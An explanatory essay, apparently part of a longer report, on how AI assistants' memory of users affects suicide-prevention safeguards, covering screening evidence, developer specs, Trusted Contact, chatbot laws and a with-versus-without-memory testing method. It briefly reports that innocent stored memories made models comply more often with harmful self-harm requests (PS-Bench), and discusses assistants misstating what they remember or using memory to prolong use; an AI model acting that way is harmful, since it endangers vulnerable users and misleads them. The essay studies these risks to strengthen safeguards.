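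The company needs to consider what would happen if this memory were wrong, but it doesn't need to know how often memories fail in these ways. If the assistant stops explaining what a crisis line is because it mistakenly remembers that Callum already knows, he can ask, so that explanation can vary from user to user. The protection should stay if a mistake could lead to his death, or if he would have no way to notice and undo it.

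The test applies only to removing protections. It therefore avoids the objection that it would forbid all reliance on records that might be wrong, which every professional depends on. A doctor who avoids penicillin because of a mistaken note about an allergy usually does little harm by choosing another drug, but one who prescribes it because of a mistaken note that there is no allergy could kill the patient. Adding protections can also do serious harm, for instance if a company alerts a violent partner, so whether to add an alert depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm a mistake would do.

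The test also does not account for the drawbacks of keeping a protection. A weekly question about suicide might irritate Callum so much that he stops writing. The best way to reduce that risk is to keep the safeguard's purpose fixed and let the assistant adapt the wording.

| Safeguard | What stays the same | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing instructions for self-harm | Nobody gets usable details of a method | Tone, length and the safer help on offer |
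| Asking about present danger | A worrying message gets a clear question about suicide | Wording agreed with the user |
| A route to human help | Anyone who may be in danger can reach a person at once | Which service or contact comes first |
| Honesty | True answers about being an AI and about what it remembers | How much detail to volunteer |
| Not using memory to prolong use | The assistant lets people leave | How it says goodbye |
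| Control over memory | The user can see, correct and delete it | Menus, spoken requests, reminders |
| An equal minimum | A stranger's reply would be safe for someone in Ruth's position | Extra help that draws on history |

Instructions for self-harm are the easiest case, and an assistant should refuse to give them to any user. Suppose it remembers that a user writes crime novels. If he gave up writing a year ago, or only claimed to write to get an answer, a description of a method could kill him. In PS-Bench, innocent memories made models comply with harmful requests more often, which is a further reason to allow no exception. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse instructions for suicide or self-harm, redirect the user towards something safer and show local crisis resources. The assistant can still adapt its refusal to the person,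 for example by offering to help the novelist write what a character's family notices and how they react.

Even someone who has used an assistant for a year can lose track of the fact that it is an AI. If he sincerely asks whether he is talking to a person, the assistant should answer honestly, and a note that he enjoys role-play is a bad reason to stay in character. The assistant also has to be truthful about its memory. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec forbids a model to claim that something is stored, deleted or forgotten when it doesn't know. If Ruth asks whether her disclosure is gone, the assistant could say, "I can't check that, but your settings list what I've saved." She may find that less comforting than "yes", but she can rely on it.

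Using memory to keep Callum talking would not benefit him even if every memory were accurate, so nothing would offset the risk. Professions enforce similar boundaries even after a relationship ends. The American Psychological Association's ethics code bars psychologists from sexual relationships with former clients for at least two years after therapy, and allows them after that only in the most unusual circumstances. Knowing a client's secrets gives a therapist influence over the client, so knowing the client well can't be a reason to relax the rule.

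Users need control over memory so they can correct errors. If the assistant has recorded that Callum exaggerates, he can correct the entry only if he can see it. A company might reasonably remind long-term users about their settings less often than new users, as long as the settings keep working. Ruth can also limit her own control in advance, for instance by agreeing while she is calm that a short safety note will remain for two weeks after a deletion.

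The level of the equal minimum matters because a company could treat everyone alike by giving everyone too little protection. Ines may have turned memory off or be writing from a friend's laptop, and neither makes her safer. The company should therefore base the minimum on what someone in Ruth's position would need from an assistant that knew nothing about her.

### Asking whenever there is reason to

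Some hospitals screen every patient for suicide risk, whatever the reason for their visit. When the US study ED-SAFE introduced this in eight emergency departments, the share of visits with a recorded screening rose from 26% to 84%, and the share in which staff detected a risk rose from 2.9% to 5.7%. On those figures, staff had been missing about half of the patients that universal screening would have identified.

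Detection alone didn't keep those patients much safer. Among patients at risk, 22.9% attempted suicide within a year under usual care, 21.5% when staff added universal screening, and 18.3% when they also added further assessment, a safety plan and follow-up phone calls. Only the last group did significantly better than the usual-care group. The three phases ran one after another, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed. Still, the results suggest that screening helps mainly when further care follows it.

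In 2023 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to say whether screening all adults for suicide risk in primary care does more good than harm. This is a reason for an assistant not to ask Ruth about suicide during routine requests, such as for a recipe, but it doesn't justify leaving the question out when her message is worrying.

A reassuring history should not stop an assistant from asking a user about suicide. The UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health has repeatedly found that, for most of the patients who died by suicide, clinicians had judged the immediate risk to be low or absent at their last contact. An assistant with a few months of chats has less information than those clinicians, who had met the patients and could read their records.

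Poor wording can also discourage a truthful answer. Rose McCabe and colleagues studied recordings of psychiatric appointments in England and reported in 2017 that roughly three quarters of the questions about suicide invited a "no", as "You're not feeling suicidal?" does. Patients were more likely to deny suicidal thoughts when asked this way. An assistant that has heard "no" from Callum most weeks could start asking this way too. It can use words he has agreed to, such as "Is it only the essay tonight, or thoughts of suicide too?", as long as they make it easy for him to say yes.

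### The same crisis line, twenty times

Suppose Callum has seen the same message with the same phone number twenty times since September, and he asks the assistant to stop.

If remarks like "this essay is killing me" triggered most of the twenty messages, the company's detector is too sensitive. The company should fix that for everyone, including Ines, who would find the message just as irrelevant.

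Repetition also weakens warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Callum has probably stopped reading the message, so showing it a twenty-first time may protect the company more than him.

However, twenty uneventful occasions are weak evidence about the next one. Suppose there were a 1% chance each time that he really needed the number. If the occasions were independent, the chance that he wouldn't have needed it on any of the twenty is

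0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82

His history so far is what we would expect even if every one of those messages carried a real risk, so it can't show that the next one will be harmless.

The assistant should therefore keep directing Callum to help but change how it does so. On a calm day, it could ask whether he has ever rung the line. Perhaps he hates phone calls, or once waited half an hour and gave up. It could then find alternatives, such as a text service or his university's night-time listening service, and ask which he would use. After that, if he sends a mildly worrying message, the assistant might end its reply with one line, "The text service is open if you want it." If he says he is thinking of ending his life, it should give the full details and the emergency number, even if he has seen them before.

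Memory improves this safeguard, because without it the assistant might give a number that doesn't suit the user. But stored details go out of date. If Callum has moved abroad, last year's text service may not work, so the assistant needs to check that it covers where he is now.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes a similar distinction. A user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. Callum might still want the last line removed. The assistant can tell him that it will keep the line short and explain why it won't drop it.

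### What developers have committed to

The constitution also lists protections that businesses building products on Claude can't switch off. Claude should point people to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It shouldn't manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency. These protections should apply equally to a new user and one Claude has known for a year, so they already come close to a minimum that doesn't depend on memory.

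OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec deals with memory more directly. According to Cornelißen, a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risks that the information is out of date, that the model has misread it or that the wrong person will see it. It should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a standing preference unless the user says so. So if Callum asks not to be questioned about suicide while he finishes an essay, the request should lapse when the essay is finished.

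Under the Spec, preferences inferred from context also never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. This helps when an assistant only guesses that Ruth dislikes crisis lines, but less if she has said so outright. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that users can explicitly override principles the Spec ranks at user level, so much depends on the rank OpenAI gives each safeguard. Mowshowitz finds that the company's absolute limits, which it calls red lines, are unchanged from the previous version.

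The new text also says models should work context into their replies silently or naturally where possible, as Mowshowitz summarises it. That would spare Ruth an awkward reference to last month, but it could also hide why the assistant asks her about suicide sooner than it asks others. The Spec partly makes up for this by requiring full and accurate answers to questions about how the model used context, and by saying that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better reply without personalisation. A company can only ensure the latter if it compares replies with and without personalisation.

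Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The examples Cornelißen describes fit this criticism. Few people would dispute that a model shouldn't reveal a user's pregnancy in a draft to her colleagues, or that an agent that pays bills should check before paying into a changed bank account. An example about the twentieth crisis-line message would give a model more guidance, because the user's stated wish and his safety may conflict.

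Microsoft has gone less far on this subject. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027. The draft is mainly about keeping people in control of very powerful systems. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft asked for comments on the draft, so the final version could still address what a model should do when a familiar user is in distress.

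### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI also began introducing Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that gives adults a way to involve someone they know. Parents with linked accounts could already receive alerts about their teenagers.

Ruth could name one adult, such as Leah, as her contact in her settings. Leah then gets an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept. The feature does nothing until she accepts. Ruth can later change or remove her contact, and Leah can withdraw at any time.

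An alert begins when an automated system detects that Ruth may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells her that it may notify Leah, and suggests ways to start a conversation with her. A small team of trained people reviews the case. If they agree that the concern may be serious, Leah receives a short message by email, by text or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks her to check in with Ruth and links to advice on how to do that. It contains no transcript or details of the chat.

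This design answers much of the case against alerts. Ruth was calm when she chose Leah, and she finds out about a possible alert before Leah does. Human review should remove some false alarms, which matters because danger is far from certain even when someone has recently attempted suicide and sends a flagged message. The brief message also limits what Leah learns, though Ruth can't take back what it reveals.

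However, OpenAI aims to complete reviews in under an hour, which is far too slow if Ruth has already taken an overdose, so ChatGPT still has to urge her to call the emergency services. The warning may also lead her to take back what she said or remove Leah as her contact. The feature doesn't help people who have nobody to name, some of whom rely on an assistant most.

Trusted Contact therefore adds to the minimum but can't replace it. It also doesn't depend on familiarity, because Ines could set it up on her first day. OpenAI doesn't say whether a user's history can contribute to an alert. If it can, Leah could get a frightening message for no reason because a note wrongly attributes a sister's suicide attempt to Ruth. So the reviewers should check what Ruth wrote that night before relying on the note.

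### What the law requires

Several laws now cover chatbots that act as companions. Some general-purpose assistants probably fall under them too.

| Law | Date | When a user may be suicidal | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | The operator must refer the user to a crisis service | Not named, but the chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship across interactions |
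| New York, law on AI companions | In force since November 2025 | The operator must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services | Part of the definition of a companion |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed September 2026; most duties start in July 2027 | Children get extra crisis protections | Off by default for children |
| China, rules on human-like AI services | Draft of December 2025 | A person takes over the conversation and contacts someone close to the user | Users can delete their chat history |

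California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The law makes no exception for users who have seen the referral before, but it doesn't specify the wording, so an operator could give Callum a one-line referral to the text service he chose.

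From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they issued. Twenty referrals to Callum will count the same as one to each of twenty people, and the total won't show whether anyone used the phone number they were given. An operator might therefore look more careful the more often it repeats a referral. The law also requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods. This requirement could do more good than the reporting if those methods reduce false alarms about essays.

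SB 243 never uses the word "memory", but *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that the statute's definition can include a chatbot nobody designed as a companion, if it can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs. New York's definition requires, among other things, that the system retain information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction. Memory can therefore bring an assistant under New York's law, while one that forgets everything appears to fall outside it. Someone like Ines could have less legal protection with the forgetful assistant, even though she may be in just as much danger. Operators covered by New York's law must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation, however long they have used the product.

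Adam's Law goes furthest on memory. From July 2027, operators that allow children must turn off persistent conversational memory and push notifications for them by default. If an operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent with a linked account, or else offer the child a direct link to a crisis line. Operators must also assess the risk of severe psychological harm to children before releasing a new chatbot.

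The law requires more protection when information is missing. Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone, so an adult on a service that doesn't check ages may find memory off by default. Where California's rules for social media set the standard, the proposed regulations don't accept a user's own statement of age as proof. This is similar to the distinction between verifying that a user is a nurse and remembering that they said so.

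Turning memory off may limit how much a company learns about a child, and perhaps how attached the child becomes to the assistant. But a 16-year-old who shares her safety plan on Monday may then have to share it again on Tuesday. According to a California State Senate press release, only a parent can change the defaults, so she might have to tell a parent why she wants memory on, and she may have good reasons not to do that yet. The assistant should at least suggest that she save a copy of the plan herself, and its reply on Tuesday has to be safe even if she doesn't share the plan again.

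Under China's draft, if a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, the provider would have to have a person take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Trusted Contact alerts someone only if the user opted in. The draft's rule would also cover users who had not opted in, but it could stop some users from mentioning suicide.

None of these laws lets an operator do less in a crisis because it knows the user well. They also don't require anyone to check whether memory weakens the safeguards they impose. A company could have an excellent written protocol and still run an assistant that follows it less often with long-term users.

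### Testing with and without memory

A company can test whether memory changes a safeguard by sending the same message with and without memory and comparing the replies. Guo and colleagues did this for harmful requests in PS-Bench. The method works for every safeguard in the table, provided the company measures the right outcome for each.

Suppose a developer sends its assistant 1,000 worrying messages (an invented figure), first without memory and then with a stored history, and checks whether each reply asks clearly about suicide.

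| | Asks with memory | Doesn't ask with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Asks without memory | 840 | 60 |
| Doesn't ask without memory | 60 | 40 |

The assistant asks in 900 replies under both conditions, so a comparison of averages would find no difference. Yet memory went with the loss of the question in 60 cases. The rate of lost safeguards is

*L* = *n*<sub>lost</sub> / *n*<sub>safe</sub> = 60 / 900 ≈ 6.7%

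where *n*<sub>safe</sub> is the number of replies that had the safeguard without memory, and *n*<sub>lost</sub> is how many of those lost it with memory. The 60 replies that gained a question are welcome, but they don't make up for the losses, because they would go to different people.

Some of the losses may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. To measure this, the company should run the test without memory twice. If 18 of the 900 replies lose the question on the second run, the background rate is 2%, and memory accounts for roughly the other 4.7 percentage points. The company should still try to reduce the background rate, because those losses affect Ines as well.

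The stored histories should include the kinds of failure that the original test covers. One might wrongly list the user as a nurse, another might contain worries that ended last year, and a third might be accurate but make a dangerous request look innocent. A fourth could include a note such as "doesn't want to be asked about suicide". A history full of recipes would show whether even unrelated memories have an effect. A test that used only recipes could make an unsafe assistant look safe, because memories on the same theme as a request did the most damage in PS-Bench.

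Whoever judges the replies should look for the safeguard and ignore style. "Is it only the essay tonight, or thoughts of suicide too?" counts as asking, but "You're safe tonight, aren't you?" doesn't, because it encourages the user to say yes even if it isn't true. A model could do most of the judging, with clinicians checking a sample. OpenAI compared everyday replies with and without safety summaries by measuring which ones people preferred, but a user may well prefer a reply that leaves out an awkward question.

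A test that finds no lost safeguards must also include enough cases to be informative. If a company finds none in *n* independent pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Three hundred pairs can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, and 3,000 pairs can rule out rates above about 0.1%. Running the same ten histories hundreds of times wouldn't give that much assurance, because the results wouldn't be independent.

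The test should also continue for several turns, because the assistant might give in only when Callum objects to the question a second time. It should use the product's real memory system, since a history pasted into the prompt would miss retrieval failures. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the memory system.

Defenders of uniform rules argue that memory makes an assistant much harder to audit, and they are right if the auditor has to judge every way in which a reply might differ. It is far easier to check that a short list of safeguards holds across varied histories. Outside auditors may still have to chat for weeks to build up each history, but companies could spare them this by providing test accounts into which they can load a history directly.
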